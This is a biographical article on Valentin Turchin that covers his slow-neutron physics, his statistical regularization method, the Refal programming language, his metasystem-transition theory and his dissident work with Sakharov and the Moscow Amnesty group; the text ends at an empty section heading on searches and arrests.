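# Valentin Turchin (1931–2010): physicist, cyberneticist, Soviet dissident and professor in New York

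## From neutron physics to the programming language Refal, 1931 to about 1970

Valentin Fyodorovich Turchin (14 February 1931 – 7 April 2010) was a Soviet physicist and computer scientist who created the programming language Refal, wrote on cybernetics and politics, and worked for human rights alongside the physicist Andrei Sakharov. He left the Soviet Union in 1977 and taught computer science in New York until 1999.

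### Science and the state after Stalin

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded the field with a 1948 book. Soviet journalists began to attack cybernetics in 1950, when the party's propaganda department wanted more anti-American material. Few of these critics had read Wiener. They produced only about ten articles and pamphlets, but readers took these for the official line, and in 1954 the *Short Philosophical Dictionary* still defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience".

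Stalin had died the year before, and the official line soon changed. In 1955 the party's philosophical journal printed two articles defending cybernetics. Wiener's book came out in Russian in 1958, the Academy of Sciences set up a Council on Cybernetics in 1959, and in 1961 a party congress declared the field one of the major tools for building communism. Geneticists and structural linguists, whose work Stalin's officials had obstructed, protected it by calling it cybernetics. So by the early 1960s a physicist who wanted to move into computing, or to describe evolution and society as systems of control, could respectably call his work cybernetics too.

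The state was still his only possible employer. It ran the universities, research institutes and scientific publishers, so a scientist who lost its favour could not take his skills elsewhere. Having no officially recognised job was an offence called parasitism. In 1964 a Leningrad court sentenced the poet Joseph Brodsky to five years of internal exile for it. Writers whose work the censors rejected turned to samizdat, uncensored writing that readers typed out and passed on. Turchin's own samizdat essay of 1968 started the quarrel that led to the loss of his posts.

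### Slow neutrons at Obninsk

Turchin received his first degree, in theoretical physics, from Moscow University in 1952. He was at the Institute for Physics of Energy in Obninsk from 1953 to 1964, according to the curriculum vitae in *About Valentin Turchin* (1993), a page from Principia Cybernetica, the philosophical project he later helped to found. The Soviet Union started its first nuclear power station in Obninsk, south-west of Moscow, in 1954.

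He earned both Soviet higher degrees there, the candidate of sciences (roughly a PhD) and the doctor of sciences, for which a researcher usually wrote a second thesis years later. Turchin's former student Cliff Joslyn dates them to 1957 and 1963 in Principia Cybernetica's *Biographical Notes on Valentin Turchin*. *Turchin Valentin Fedorovich*, on the Russian mathematics portal Math-Net.Ru, gives 1957 for the doctorate. That date probably belongs to the lower degree, because Turchin himself listed a "Ph.D." under 1957 and a full Soviet doctorate at 26 would have been remarkable.

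He studied how slow neutrons behave. A neutron leaves a fission reaction at great speed and loses energy in collisions until it moves about as fast as the atoms around it. Its wavelength is then close to the distance between neighbouring atoms in a solid, and its energy is close to that of a single atomic vibration. X-rays can have the same wavelength, but they carry hundreds of thousands of times more energy, so the small amount they exchange with a vibrating atom is very hard to detect, while with neutrons it is easy. An experimenter sends a beam of neutrons of known energy into a sample, then records the angles at which they come out and how much energy they have gained or lost. The angles depend on the atoms' positions and the energy changes on their motion. A Fourier transform in space and time turns these measurements into a correlation function, which gives the chance of finding an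 atom at a certain distance from a spot where an atom was a certain time earlier. Reactor physicists need the same data, since slow neutrons sustain the chain reaction in most reactors and the surrounding material determines how they slow down.

Turchin's main contribution to neutron physics was a textbook, published in Russian in 1962 and in English in 1965. Donald Parks, a theoretical physicist at General Atomic in San Diego, reviewed it in *Slow Neutrons* (1966). About two-thirds of the book deals with scattering. Turchin starts from the basic quantities, applies the formalism to simple cases such as a free particle and a single oscillator, and then connects scattering with the correlations of atomic motion in liquids and crystals. Parks thought this part was successful, but he found the rest, on how neutrons slow down and diffuse, "scanty and old-fashioned", with no real connection to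 reactor design. He also found serious errors. For instance, Turchin explained the word "coherent" by interference between the scattered wave and the incoming one, when it refers to interference between waves scattered from different nuclei. Parks still recommended the book as "the best of a set consisting, at present, of only one element". So Turchin, at 31, had written the first systematic treatment of a young subject, though the review does not show that he made a discovery in it.

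The Obninsk physicists also collected jokes. Turchin appears as a compiler and translator in the library record for the 2017 reprint of *Fiziki prodolzhayut shutit* ("Physicists Keep Joking"), an anthology of scientific humour by Konobeev, Pavlinchuk and colleagues. It is the sequel to *Fiziki shutyat* ("Physicists Joke", 1966), and accounts of the Obninsk circle usually credit the same group with both.

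### Recovering a function from noisy data

Every measuring instrument distorts the signal from a sample to some extent. A spectrometer, for example, smears each sharp line into a hump, and the physicist has to work back from the humps to the lines. Turchin worked on this general problem after he moved to Moscow. His earliest paper on it, *Solution of the Fredholm equation of the first kind* (Turchin, 1967), reached the journal in January 1966. The fullest account is a review article, *The use of mathematical-statistics methods in the solution of incorrectly posed problems* (Turchin, Kozlov and Malkevich, 1971), which came out in Russian in November 1970.

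The measured data have the form

f = Kφ + noise,

where φ is the unknown function (the true spectrum, say), K is the known smearing and f is the list of readings. It looks as if one need only invert K. Turchin and colleagues show why that fails. Take the true φ and add a rapid ripple to it, C sin(2πnx/(b − a)), where b − a is the length of the interval and n the number of waves in it. Because K averages over neighbouring points, the crests and troughs of the ripple almost cancel in the data. However large C is, some n makes the ripple's effect on the data smaller than the measurement error. Two wildly different functions then fit the same readings equally well.

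One can split φ into components, and K shrinks each one by multiplying it by its own factor λ. Inversion divides by λ, so a measurement error s becomes an error s/λ in the answer. The error grows most in the finest ripples, which have the smallest λ. A finer grid does not help, because it only adds more such components.

Statistical regularization adds what the physicist knew beforehand. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of φ after the measurement as proportional to two factors multiplied together: the probability of the readings if φ were true, and the probability of φ before anyone measured anything. If all readings have the same normally distributed error s, the product is

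exp(−|f − Kφ|² / 2s²) × exp(−α φᵀΩφ / 2).

The matrix Ω measures roughness. φᵀΩφ is, in effect, the sum of the squares of some derivative of φ, often the second, and so it is large for a jagged function and small for a smooth one. The number α sets how strongly the physicist expects smoothness. Turchin and his co-authors chose this form because, of all distributions with a given average roughness, it assumes the least besides. The best estimate is the peak of the product, which is also its mean, and one finds it by solving

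(KᵀK + s²αΩ) φ = Kᵀf,

where Kᵀ is the transpose of K. With α = 0 this is ordinary least squares. With α above zero, the extra term keeps the matrix from being nearly singular. The method also supplies error bars, as the square roots of the diagonal entries of s²(KᵀK + s²αΩ)⁻¹.

Where K and Ω share the same components, the effect is simple to follow. Each component of the inverted data gets multiplied by

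λ²γ² / (λ²γ² + s²),

where γ is the size one expected that component to have. Suppose that γ is 1 and the measurement error s is 0.01. If K passes a component at full strength, the factor is 0.9999 and the measurement stands. If K shrinks the component a thousandfold, plain inversion gives it an error of 10, ten times the expected size. The factor is now about 0.01, so the formula discards nearly all of the reading, and the error drops to about 1, which is simply the uncertainty the physicist started with.

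Turchin and his colleagues credit the equation to Phillips and note that the mathematician Andrei Tikhonov arrived at it independently by postulating it. They added a statistical interpretation, with error bars and methods for choosing α from the data when the right value isn't known beforehand. One can take the most probable α given the readings, average the answer over all values of α, or take the smoothest family of functions that still fits the readings within their error. They tested their programs by smearing invented functions, adding random errors and then reconstructing the originals. In every trial, the result agreed with the original to within the predicted error.

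The answer now depends on an assumption, but Turchin and his co-authors argued that it always did, since least squares amounts to assuming that every conceivable function is equally likely, including absurdly jagged ones. They were less comfortable about cases where the physicist knows only that φ is smooth, which they called a serious and general problem. Their test on real data avoided it, because years of direct measurements had already shown how air temperatures at different heights vary together, and these statistics supplied the prior. The task was to estimate the temperature at each height from satellite measurements of infrared radiation from carbon dioxide at wavelengths near 15 micrometres, since radiation in different parts of this band comes from different heights. Meteorologists wanted the temperatures to within one or two degrees.

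This is probably Turchin's most durable work in physics. The journal *Uspekhi Fizicheskikh Nauk* lists 291 papers that cite the Russian original of the review (1970), several of them from 2026. *Application of Turchin's method of statistical regularization* (2018), by physicists in Moscow, describes a new implementation. The method also has a small connection to his political life, because Sakharov was the academician who presented a refinement of it to the Academy's journal, Turchin and Turovtseva's *A method of statistical regularization with a posteriori estimation of the error* (1973).

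### The Keldysh Institute and the purpose of Refal

In 1964 the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, now named after its director, Mstislav Keldysh, invited Turchin to join. He had begun to explore what computers could do for physics at Obninsk, and the institute was a natural place to continue. Its staff had already programmed the Strela, an early Soviet computer, to manipulate trigonometric and power series, and in the year he arrived a group there took up similar methods for celestial mechanics. Regularization requires a computer for arithmetic, but much of a theorist's work is rearranging formulas, which the programming languages of the day handled poorly.

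Turchin created Refal in response, but he wanted something wider than a language for algebra. He wanted a metalanguage, a language for describing other languages. *Bazisnyi Refal* (1977), a manual from TsNIPIASS, a Soviet computing institute of the construction industry, gives the reasoning. Specialists in any field have their own concepts and would like to use them to instruct a machine. But each specialised language needs a translator program, which is not worth writing if the language has few users. In a good metalanguage, one could write the translator as a list of rules that define each concept in terms of simpler ones.

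The Refal manual builds everything on a single operation called concretization, the step from a name to its value, as from "28 + 7" to "35". A program is a set of sentences, each of which states what may replace what. In the manual's comparison with grammar, ordinary programming languages consist of commands in the imperative mood, which leaves computers at the level of animals. Refal's sentences are descriptions in the indicative mood, like most of human language.

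Refal can fairly be called a language of the mid-1960s that became public in 1968, though its dates vary by about three years depending on what one counts. According to the manual, Turchin and his collaborators created it in 1965–1966. In 1966 he published a paper on a metalanguage for describing algorithmic languages. *Introduction to the Refal programming language*, a lecture at a Russian software seminar (Konovalov 2021), lists the 1968 article "Metaalgorithmic language" as the first publication and places the name Refal, short in Russian for "algorithmic language of recursive functions", in print that same year. Turchin and two colleagues also presented an interpreter at a conference in Kiev in 1968, so the language ran on a machine by then.

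### A short program

The program below tests whether a word is a palindrome. It uses the notation of Refal-5, a dialect from the 1980s, which puts function calls in angle brackets. In the 1960s, Turchin marked a function call with the letter K and a closing sign instead.

```
Palindrome {
  = True;
  s.1 = True;
  s.1 e.2 s.1 = <Palindrome e.2>;
  e.1 = False;
}
```

Each line has a pattern on the left of the equals sign and a replacement on the right. The computer tries the lines from top to bottom and uses the first one whose pattern fits. A variable that begins with "s" stands for exactly one symbol, and one that begins with "e" stands for any run of symbols, including none. If a variable occurs twice in a pattern, both occurrences must have the same value.

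Given the word "level", the computer skips the empty pattern and the single-symbol pattern. The pattern `s.1 e.2 s.1` matches, with "l" at both ends and "eve" between them, so the call becomes `<Palindrome 'eve'>`. The same pattern matches again, with "e" at both ends, and leaves `<Palindrome 'v'>`. This matches the single-symbol pattern, so the result is True. With "lever", `s.1` would have to be both "l" and "r", so the computer goes on to the last line and returns False.

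Some patterns fit in more than one way. For example, `e.1 's' e.2` could split "expressiveness" at any of its four letters s. Refal then gives the leftmost "e" variable the shortest value that works, here "expre". Turchin took this convention from the normal algorithms of the Soviet mathematician A. A. Markov (Lisitsa and Nemytykh, 2015, *Finite Countermodel Based Verification for Program Transformation*).

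Refal resembles Lisp, which John McCarthy designed in the United States in 1958, in that both languages work on symbols and rely on functions that call themselves. A Lisp list is a chain of two-part cells, each with an item and a link to the rest, so a program can reach the first item immediately but must go through the whole chain to reach the last. A Lisp programmer would probably test for a palindrome by reversing the list and comparing the two, which takes one line but builds a second list. A Refal program can reach a sequence from either end, and a pattern can split it anywhere. Konovalov adds that this convenience makes the language hard to implement. Linked lists and arrays each make some basic operations fast and others, such as copying or joining long sequences, slow.

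The 1977 manual says that Refal is closest to the American language SNOBOL, which Refal's creators did not know at the time, and that it lacks SNOBOL's jump instruction. The manual also describes Refal as combining Lisp's recursive functions with the string patterns of COMIT, another American language, but does not say that Refal's creators were unaware of either. This supports a narrower claim than the one made by Turchin's admirers, who have written that he developed Refal independently of Western work.

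### Refal in Soviet use

By 1977 Refal ran on most of the common Soviet mainframes, including the BESM-6, the Minsk-32 and the ES series. Moscow State University and the engineering-physics institute MIFI had helped prepare the manual, which was for people automating planning and design in construction. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Refal*, which Turchin originated, lists the language's uses as translation between programming languages and between natural languages, computer algebra, and theorem proving. It also cites calculations in theoretical physics published in a nuclear-physics journal in 1971. Engineers at the Keldysh Institute built hardware for Refal, the ES-2702 symbol processor. Smirnov (2003) recounts its history in *The Hardware realization of the language Refal in the Keldysh Institute*.

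Several institutions used Refal over many years, but it is unclear how widely it was used overall. Joslyn wrote in the *Biographical Notes* in 1990 that Refal was the "AI language of choice" in the Soviet Union, but he gave no figures and was by then Turchin's collaborator. *Refal on Server Side*, written by developers who had every reason to promote the language, describes its following as mainly scientific.

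Joslyn later also called Turchin a founding father of artificial intelligence in the Soviet Union. The claim has some basis. Theorem proving and machine translation counted as artificial intelligence in the 1960s, and Turchin gave Soviet researchers a home-grown tool for both at about the time when Americans were using Lisp for the same purposes. But creating a tool for a field is not the same as founding it, and historians of the Keldysh Institute place Refal under other subjects. *Informatics in Keldysh Institute. 1960s* (Lukhovitskaya and Ezerova, 2013) treats it together with compilers and operating systems, and *On the History of Computer Algebra at the Keldysh Institute* (2011) treats it as part of the mechanical handling of formulas. Other Soviet groups had meanwhile started on artificial intelligence without Refal. Mikhail Bongard was working on pattern recognition, and a Moscow team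 wrote a chess program that beat a program from Stanford in a match of 1966–67. The evidence supports calling Turchin a founder of symbolic computing in the Soviet Union, but the broader title rests on the word of Joslyn, who was his friend.

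## Political essays, a theory of evolution and the loss of his posts, 1968 to 1974

Turchin entered politics in 1968, the year Refal became public. Hundreds of Soviet scientists and other intellectuals signed letters that year against the crackdown on dissidents before and during the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia. Turchin was one of them, according to the foreword by Loren Graham, a historian at Columbia University, to Turchin's *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977). In the autumn Turchin wrote a pamphlet, "The Inertia of Fear", which circulated in samizdat. The *Chronicle of Current Events*, a samizdat bulletin that recorded human-rights violations from 1968 to 1982, described it in one line of its *News of samizdat* for February 1969 as a philosophical examination of contemporary society, and by April 1970 was calling it well known.

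### "The Inertia of Fear"

In the 1970s Turchin rewrote the 1968 pamphlet as a book with the same title. The first part was in samizdat by the end of 1975, and the whole book, 250 pages long and subtitled "Socialism and Totalitarianism", followed in 1976. Khronika Press in New York published it in Russian in 1977. In January 1978 Radio Liberty, which broadcast to the Soviet Union from Munich, recorded a reading of the last two chapters. Columbia University Press published the English edition in 1981 as *The Inertia of Fear and the Scientific Worldview*. This edition has three parts, on totalitarianism, socialism and the choice between them.

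Joslyn uses the 1981 title for the 1968 essay and finds an emerging cybernetic theory of society in it, so he may be describing the later book. Turchin distinguished the two more carefully in his 1976 introduction, which the Chronicle's editors quoted in their *Samizdat Update, October 1976*. He called the book a new work that kept the ideas of the first version. One can therefore date the book's main ideas to 1968, but not its detailed arguments.

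The title describes the central idea, that the fear people had learned under Stalin's mass terror persisted by inertia after the terror ended and stopped them from taking any initiative. *Samizdat Update, December 1975* summarises the part on totalitarianism, in which Turchin argued that the Soviet system ends up as a static regime. He took many of his examples from his own life.

He also spent many pages attacking historical materialism, the Marxist doctrine that the way a society produces its goods ultimately determines its politics and ideas. He wrote as a scientist and cyberneticist, and described himself as a positivist, roughly someone who accepts as knowledge only what observation can test, and as a socialist but not a Marxist. He believed that world-views play the leading role in social movements, which is close to the reverse of the Marxist doctrine. If he was right, a regime that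 rests on fear and official doctrine may change once enough people think differently, and an essay can contribute to that change. An essay could change very little if economic conditions drove history.

Turchin wanted that change to be gradual and democratic. He thought critics should show the leadership a way out of the dead end rather than confront it as a hostile force. He also thought the intelligentsia was strong enough to bring about democracy and therefore had a duty to do so, though he had an extremely low opinion of the intelligentsia as it was. Not everyone in samizdat shared his faith in educated people. The Chronicle of Current Events' *Samizdat update, April 1970* summarises an anonymous 1970 article on the tasks of the democratic movement, which held that the movement could not win without mass support. The article added that ordinary people had little liking for democratic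 ideas because they saw them as a threat to full employment and free benefits.

The physicist Yuri Orlov, who belonged to the same Amnesty group as Turchin, raised a harder problem in an essay on whether a non-totalitarian socialism is possible. The essay circulated at the same time as the first part of Turchin's book, and the Chronicle of Current Events summarised them side by side. It bears directly on Turchin's socialism, though it is not a review of his work. Orlov observed that most socialist states monopolise economic initiative as far as they can, which he regarded as almost the same as monopolising political initiative. If he was right, a change of world-view would not be enough, because the economy would also have to change. Orlov proposed a socialism with decentralised private initiative but without private property. Turchin counted basic freedoms as a condition of any normal development.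 He answered reviewers of both his books in a 1982 magazine article, "Institutionalization of Values", which Principia Cybernetica lists among his works.

### The letter to the Soviet leaders

On 19 March 1970 Sakharov, Turchin and the historian Roy Medvedev wrote to the party leader Leonid Brezhnev, the prime minister Alexei Kosygin and the head of state Nikolai Podgorny. They asked for gradual but thorough democratization under the party's leadership. The full text has been translated into English, largely by machine, as *Letter from leading Soviet academicians* (Sakharov, Turchin and Medvedev, 1970).

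The three began with the economy. They wrote that growth was slowing, labour productivity was many times lower than in the capitalist countries, and the state spent a third as much on education as the United States. The newer the industry, the further behind the country was. It was ahead of America in coal, behind in oil and electricity, ten years behind in chemistry, and so far behind in the use of computers that they thought the gap could not be measured.

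They blamed habits left over from Stalin, above all the restriction of information, rather than socialism. In their account, officials kept bad news secret because hostile propagandists might use it. Middle managers therefore lacked both the facts and the authority to act, while the people at the top received incomplete, smoothed-over reports and couldn't use their power well. A simple economy could survive this, but a complex one needs information and ideas from millions of people. They compared the situation to a road junction where a traffic officer copes well until there are too many cars. Fining the drivers or replacing the officer will not clear the jam; only widening the junction will. For the same reason, they expected little from the economic reform of 1965 unless political reform went with it.

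They then set out a programme for the next four or five years. The English text has fifteen points, though the Chronicle of Current Events counts fourteen. The most important were:

- an amnesty for political prisoners, full published records of political trials, and public oversight of prisons and psychiatric institutions;
- a press law, an end to censorship before publication, and an end to the jamming of foreign radio;
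- more independence for courts and for individual enterprises;
- several candidates for each seat in party and state elections, introduced gradually;
- the restoration of all rights to the peoples whom Stalin had deported.

The authors called this only a rough plan. It was meant to prove that a programme acceptable to both the party and the country could exist, which mathematicians would call an existence theorem. They warned that without such a programme the Soviet Union would sink to a second-rate provincial power.

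The letter is milder than "The Inertia of Fear". In it, Turchin and his two co-authors promised that democratization would strengthen the party's leading role and praised the Marxist-Leninist writers around the journal *Novy Mir*. Turchin was not a Marxist, and he may have accepted such phrases to suit the addressees or his co-authors, since the three openly said that they wanted an approach the leadership could accept.

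The letter soon reached the West. An archive file, *Letter of A.D. Sakharov, V.F. Turchin and R.A. Medvedev* (1970), holds a Radio Liberty translation and copies from the émigré press, and the American *Saturday Review* printed a version in June. Sakharov and Medvedev also had to disown a forged "letter to Brezhnev" that had been circulating in Moscow under Sakharov's name since January. In December 1970 the KGB told the party's Central Committee that samizdat had been mainly literary five years earlier, but that political programmes were now spreading. It counted more than 400 samizdat studies and articles on economic, political and philosophical questions since 1965.

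The leaders were not persuaded. Sakharov repeated the main thesis in a memorandum to Brezhnev in March 1971, and fifteen months later he said he had received no answer, according to the Chronicle of Current Events' *Sakharov's "Memorandum", June 1972*. The Andrei Sakharov Foundation, in *56th anniversary of Letter of the Three* (2026), regards the letter as a forerunner of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. The reforms do resemble the letter's proposals, since Gorbachev's government ended jamming and allowed competing candidates, but this does not show that the reformers took anything from the letter. The foundation also says the three signatories demanded free elections, which is more than they asked for.

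### The metasystem transition

Turchin finished *The Phenomenon of Science* in 1970, by Joslyn's dating, so he was working on it in the same years as the pamphlet and the letter. He had started with the narrower subject of the sign systems scientists use, and found that one idea from this work seemed to fit the whole history of life. Graham places him in a long line of authors with schemes of cosmic evolution, and suspects that the title deliberately echoes *The Phenomenon of Man* by the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. But Turchin's scheme had no place for God or a life force. He saw evolution as a process of trial and error with no goal. He added cybernetics to the older schemes, along with the claim that scientific concepts evolve under the same rules as organisms.

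Turchin defines this idea, the metasystem transition, in two ways in the book's third chapter, *On the Path Toward the Human Being*. Structurally, evolution makes many copies of a system A (A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on) and joins them under a new controlling part, X, to form a metasystem. Functionally, nothing controlled the old system's highest activity, *a*, but in the new system another activity, *b*, controls it. Controlling an activity means making it depend in a definite way on something else, such as the state of the surroundings.

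Turchin and Joslyn (1993) give the sequence from the first moving cells to human society:

- control of position = movement
- control of movement = irritability, or simple reflex
- control of irritability = complex reflex
- control of reflexes = associating, or conditioned reflex
- control of associating = human thinking
- control of human thinking = culture

At first, the parts of a cell drift at random. Cilia or flagella then move them, but this movement is unrelated to the surroundings. Once the cell becomes irritable, an outside stimulus directly triggers movement. In a complex reflex, a net of nerves comes between stimulus and movement, and the response also depends on a goal. Turchin imagined an animal that likes water at 16 degrees. Its nerves hold a representation of that temperature, and it swims about until the water matches.

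The next step, the control of reflexes, illustrates the scheme. An animal with fixed reflexes cannot learn, because its nerves always connect the same situations with the same actions. In Ivan Pavlov's experiments with dogs, food (S₁) puts the dog into an internal state U, which leads to salivation (R). A whistle (S₂) at first has no such effect. But if the whistle always comes with the food, the dog forms a new connection from S₂ to U, where U now stands for "whistle and food together". The whistle alone then produces U, and the dog salivates. The old activity *a* is the reflex, a fixed path from S₁ to R, and the new activity *b* is associating, which makes and unmakes such paths.

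Turchin also explained that the new ability is useful because it reduces the information an animal has to handle. If two things always occur together, the animal loses nothing by registering them as one. Some regularities, such as the tendency of neighbouring points in an image to have similar brightness, hold everywhere and for all time, so evolution can build them into the eye or brain. Others, such as the link between a certain whistle and dinner, hold only in one animal's life, so the animal has to learn them.

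An animal's associations still depend on what its surroundings present together. In Turchin's account, human beings can combine representations at will, test the results and keep the few that prove useful. Principia Cybernetica's *Human thinking* describes this as a revolt against "environmental dictatorship". Turchin warned that any theory of thinking, including his own, was still a hypothesis. At the last level, culture controls individuals' thinking, and Turchin considered science a part of culture that developed late.

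He added a rule about timing, the "law of branching growth of the penultimate level". Turchin thought that the controller X begins to form while there are only a few copies of A, and that their number then grows rapidly because X has made extra copies useful.

The two definitions do not always agree, and this is a serious weakness. Single cells multiplied, came together and specialised to form multicellular organisms, as the structural definition requires, yet this step is missing from the sequence. Turchin answered that single cells could already respond to stimuli, so no new kind of activity appeared, and that from the functional point of view the rest was a technical question. His answer is consistent, but it makes the list of levels depend on what one chooses to count as a new activity, and the theory has no independent test for this. Graham saw a related difficulty in the word *predstavlenie*,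 which Turchin used for everything from a simple animal's nerve impulses to a human mental image. The translator, Brand Frentz, settled on "representation", though Turchin had first preferred "notion". Graham thought the problem was philosophical as well as linguistic, since Turchin wanted one term for stages that he also held to be different in kind.

### From evolution to politics

According to Graham's foreword, Turchin expected the process to continue beyond the individual. People may integrate more and more closely, by the same law of branching growth, until their society becomes what he called the "Super-Being". Turchin compared society to a multicellular organism, and wrote that a vulgarised form of this comparison could easily produce the idea of a totalitarian state of the fascist type. But he argued that the possibility of vulgarising a theory is no argument against its truth, and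 in the last sections he suggested ways to integrate society without totalitarianism.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the theory gives anyone a reason to prefer freedom. Part of the theory does, because trial and error needs new variants, and a regime that suppresses unwelcome ideas cuts off their supply. The 1970 letter makes much the same case about the economy, using the cybernetic term "feedback". Other parts of the theory point the opposite way. Turchin wrote that subsystems specialise when they join a metasystem and lose the abilities they needed for independent life. This loss is harmless in muscle cells, but it would be alarming if citizens lost their independence in the same way.

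So he needed a separate commitment to individual freedom, and Graham reports that Turchin saw no ethical alternative to it, just as he saw no intellectual alternative to science. When Turchin listed the main ideas of "The Inertia of Fear" in 1976, he included basic freedoms and gradual change but did not mention the metasystem transition. He took a vocabulary and some good arguments for his politics from the theory, but his democratic convictions did not depend on it.

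### How he lost his work

Accounts of Turchin's dismissal differ on the order of events. Joslyn wrote in 1990 that Turchin lost his research laboratory after the 1968 essay and his post at the institute in 1974. Graham, writing in June 1977, put the loss of a laboratory five years later and at a different institute. He wrote that Turchin was a senior researcher at the Keldysh Institute and then headed a laboratory at the Central Scientific-Research Institute for the Design of Automated Construction Systems, apparently the TsNIPIASS that issued the 1977 Refal manual. Graham dates this job to "after 1973", but he also says Turchin was demoted from it for something he did in September 1973, so Turchin probably moved there in 1973 or earlier. Some later accounts date the move to 1974, which would leave about half a year for his appointment, demotion and dismissal.

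Joslyn and Graham each mention Turchin losing only one laboratory, and Graham wrote much closer to the events. It is therefore more likely that Joslyn linked the 1973 demotion to the wrong piece of writing than that Turchin lost two laboratories.

When Soviet newspapers attacked Sakharov in September 1973, Turchin was one of the few people in the country who defended him. Sakharov later said that Turchin's statement, which was published in the West, explained his views on international problems. In an interview in August 1974, Sakharov summed up those views by saying that disarmament requires trust between countries, which is impossible without free speech, a free exchange of information and respect for individual rights. Sakharov's critics accused him of attaching too many conditions to détente. According to Graham, people at Turchin's institute denounced him for the statement, and he was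 demoted from head of laboratory to senior research associate. He continued to speak up for human rights, and the institute dismissed him in July 1974.

Sakharov appealed to the scientists of the world on 9 July. The Chronicle of Current Events' *Letters and Statements, December 1974* quotes him as saying that Turchin had lost every chance of scientific work and teaching and faced "unemployment and privations" because of the statement of September 1973. In *Soviet human rights activists to Amnesty International*, the historian Benjamin Nathans dates the firing later, within months of Amnesty's recognition of the Moscow group in September 1974. This cannot be right, because Sakharov made his appeal two months before the recognition. Amnesty may still have played a part, because Turchin and the others had applied to join in October 1973. The Sakharov Foundation presents Turchin's later exile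 as a response to the 1970 letter, but if Graham is right, Turchin was put in charge of a laboratory after signing it.

A leading Soviet publisher had accepted *The Phenomenon of Science*, and its first reviewers had praised it. The publisher dropped the book only when Turchin came under attack for his other activities, so it first appeared in New York. Other institutes refused to hire him, and without a job he could now be charged with parasitism.

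## Amnesty International in Moscow, emigration and the call for a boycott, 1973 to 1987

In September 1973, the month Turchin publicly defended Sakharov, four other Muscovites founded Group-73 to help prisoners of conscience and their families. Amnesty International, which the lawyer Peter Benenson had started in London in 1961, used this term for people jailed for their beliefs who had neither used nor advocated violence. The Chronicle of Current Events' *Tverdokhlebov Trial, April 1976* lists the founders as the physicist Andrei Tverdokhlebov, Vladimir Arkhangelsky, Vladimir Albrekht and I. Korneyev.

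Tverdokhlebov had done much of the groundwork. In the early 1970s he contacted Amnesty's Dutch section and a local group in New York, which sent him newsletters and a handbook. He and Arkhangelsky circulated translated extracts in samizdat volumes titled "Amnesty International". On the night of 27 August 1973 security police searched his flat and took thousands of documents, but he and his friends went ahead with Group-73, which they modelled on Amnesty's local groups. According to Nathans, Arkhangelsky asked the Moscow City Council for permission to open a bank account for donations, and the KGB told the council to refuse. The group also telephoned a message to Amnesty in London, and delegates at its annual meeting in Vienna heard it on 15 September.

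Three weeks later, on 6 October, the members of Group-73 and seven other people, including Turchin, Orlov and the biologist Sergei Kovalyov, applied to join Amnesty. That made eleven applicants, the same number that the Chronicle of Current Events' *News in Brief, December 1974* gives for the people who announced the new group. Turchin was therefore one of eleven founding members of the Moscow Amnesty group. He is often called its founder, but this overstates his role, and if any one person deserves that title, it is Tverdokhlebov. The mistake dates back to at least 1977, when a Reuter report in a New Zealand newspaper, The Press' *Ginsburg faces 10 years jail*, called Turchin the founder. Amnesty International USA's *Statement on the Passing of Human Rights Activist Yuri Orlov* gives Orlov similar credit, saying that he helped create the branch.

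Turchin was the group's chairman, which probably explains the confusion. The Chronicle of Current Events (1974) gave him this title in its issue of 10 December 1974, in a report on a press conference on 30 October. Three weeks later it printed his telephone number and that of Tverdokhlebov, the secretary, for anyone who wanted to take part. A KGB memorandum in the Bukovsky Archive, *Goals of Helsinki Groups* (1976), puts the two men at the head of the group in 1973, but it was written three years later and gives no month. Turchin most likely became chairman around September 1974, when Amnesty recognised the group. He had lost his job two months earlier.

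### Amnesty's rule and the dispute in London

Each local Amnesty group worked for three prisoners at a time, one from a communist country, one from a capitalist country and one from the developing world. A group could not take up a prisoner from its own country. Amnesty wanted to show that it took no side in the Cold War, and help that came only from foreigners was harder to dismiss as partisan.

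This was a strange arrangement for Soviet dissidents, because the Moscow group could appeal for a playwright in Madrid but not for its members' friends in Soviet camps. Its members could still help Soviet prisoners as private citizens, and several did. Turchin seems to have been careful about the distinction. Sakharov and other activists had called the press conference of 30 October 1974 to publicise a day of protest by Soviet political prisoners, and Turchin attended only as an observer, according to *Political prisoner's day in the USSR*, the Chronicle's report, reprinted on the website The Dmitriev Affair.

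The rule was also part of Amnesty's attraction. Nathans argues that Soviet people had come to keep words like "conscience" and "dignity" for family and friends, and that Amnesty applied them to strangers. In September 1976 Turchin and Albrekht wrote to Amnesty's international council that the organisation stood above political struggle but worked on the most important political problems. They believed that only people who used such methods could achieve a "genuine integration of free people", within one country or across the planet. Turchin had been looking for this kind of integration in the last part of *The Phenomenon of Science*, and he may have seen Amnesty as a small working example of it.

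The application split Amnesty's leaders. Those in favour pointed out that 1,801 of the 1,817 local groups were in the West, which made it difficult to call the movement international. Dirk Börner, who headed the Hamburg group and supported the application, wrote that the British government would ignore a protest in *Pravda* about a jailed British activist, but that the same protest from Soviet dissidents in the London *Times* would embarrass it. He thought a Moscow group might achieve more than ten German ones.

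Seán MacBride, the Irish statesman who chaired Amnesty's executive committee, opposed admitting the Moscow group. Only governments can release political prisoners, and he had spent years building contacts with Soviet officials. They had agreed to let Amnesty send representatives to a peace congress in Moscow in October 1973. He expected to lose these contacts if Amnesty took in dissidents, and while in Moscow he refused to meet Tverdokhlebov. He also argued that a group in a country without civil liberties could not stay neutral, because the state or its opponents would manipulate it.

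News of the application got out, and a refusal would then have damaged Amnesty's reputation for impartiality. In September 1974 MacBride resigned and the committee recognised the Moscow group, but only as a local group, not a national section. The next year Amnesty International reported that it had assigned the group the cases of prisoners from Spain, Yugoslavia and Sri Lanka, and that somebody had been stopping its mail to the group almost from the start.

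The group kept working all the same. In May 1975 its Moscow members wrote to General Franco about the arrest of the playwright Alfonso Sastre, and asked President Tito to pardon a Yugoslav prisoner sentenced to three years. Nathans credits the group with helping to free prisoners in Spain, Sri Lanka and Uruguay. The evidence he quotes concerns Uruguay, whose government had been dismissing Amnesty as communist-inspired. In May 1976 Amnesty could reply that well-known Soviet human rights campaigners had signed a petition to President Bordaberry about the torture of detainees. As Börner had predicted, this made the accusation look absurd, but it does not show how much the petition contributed to anyone's release.

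### Searches and arrests

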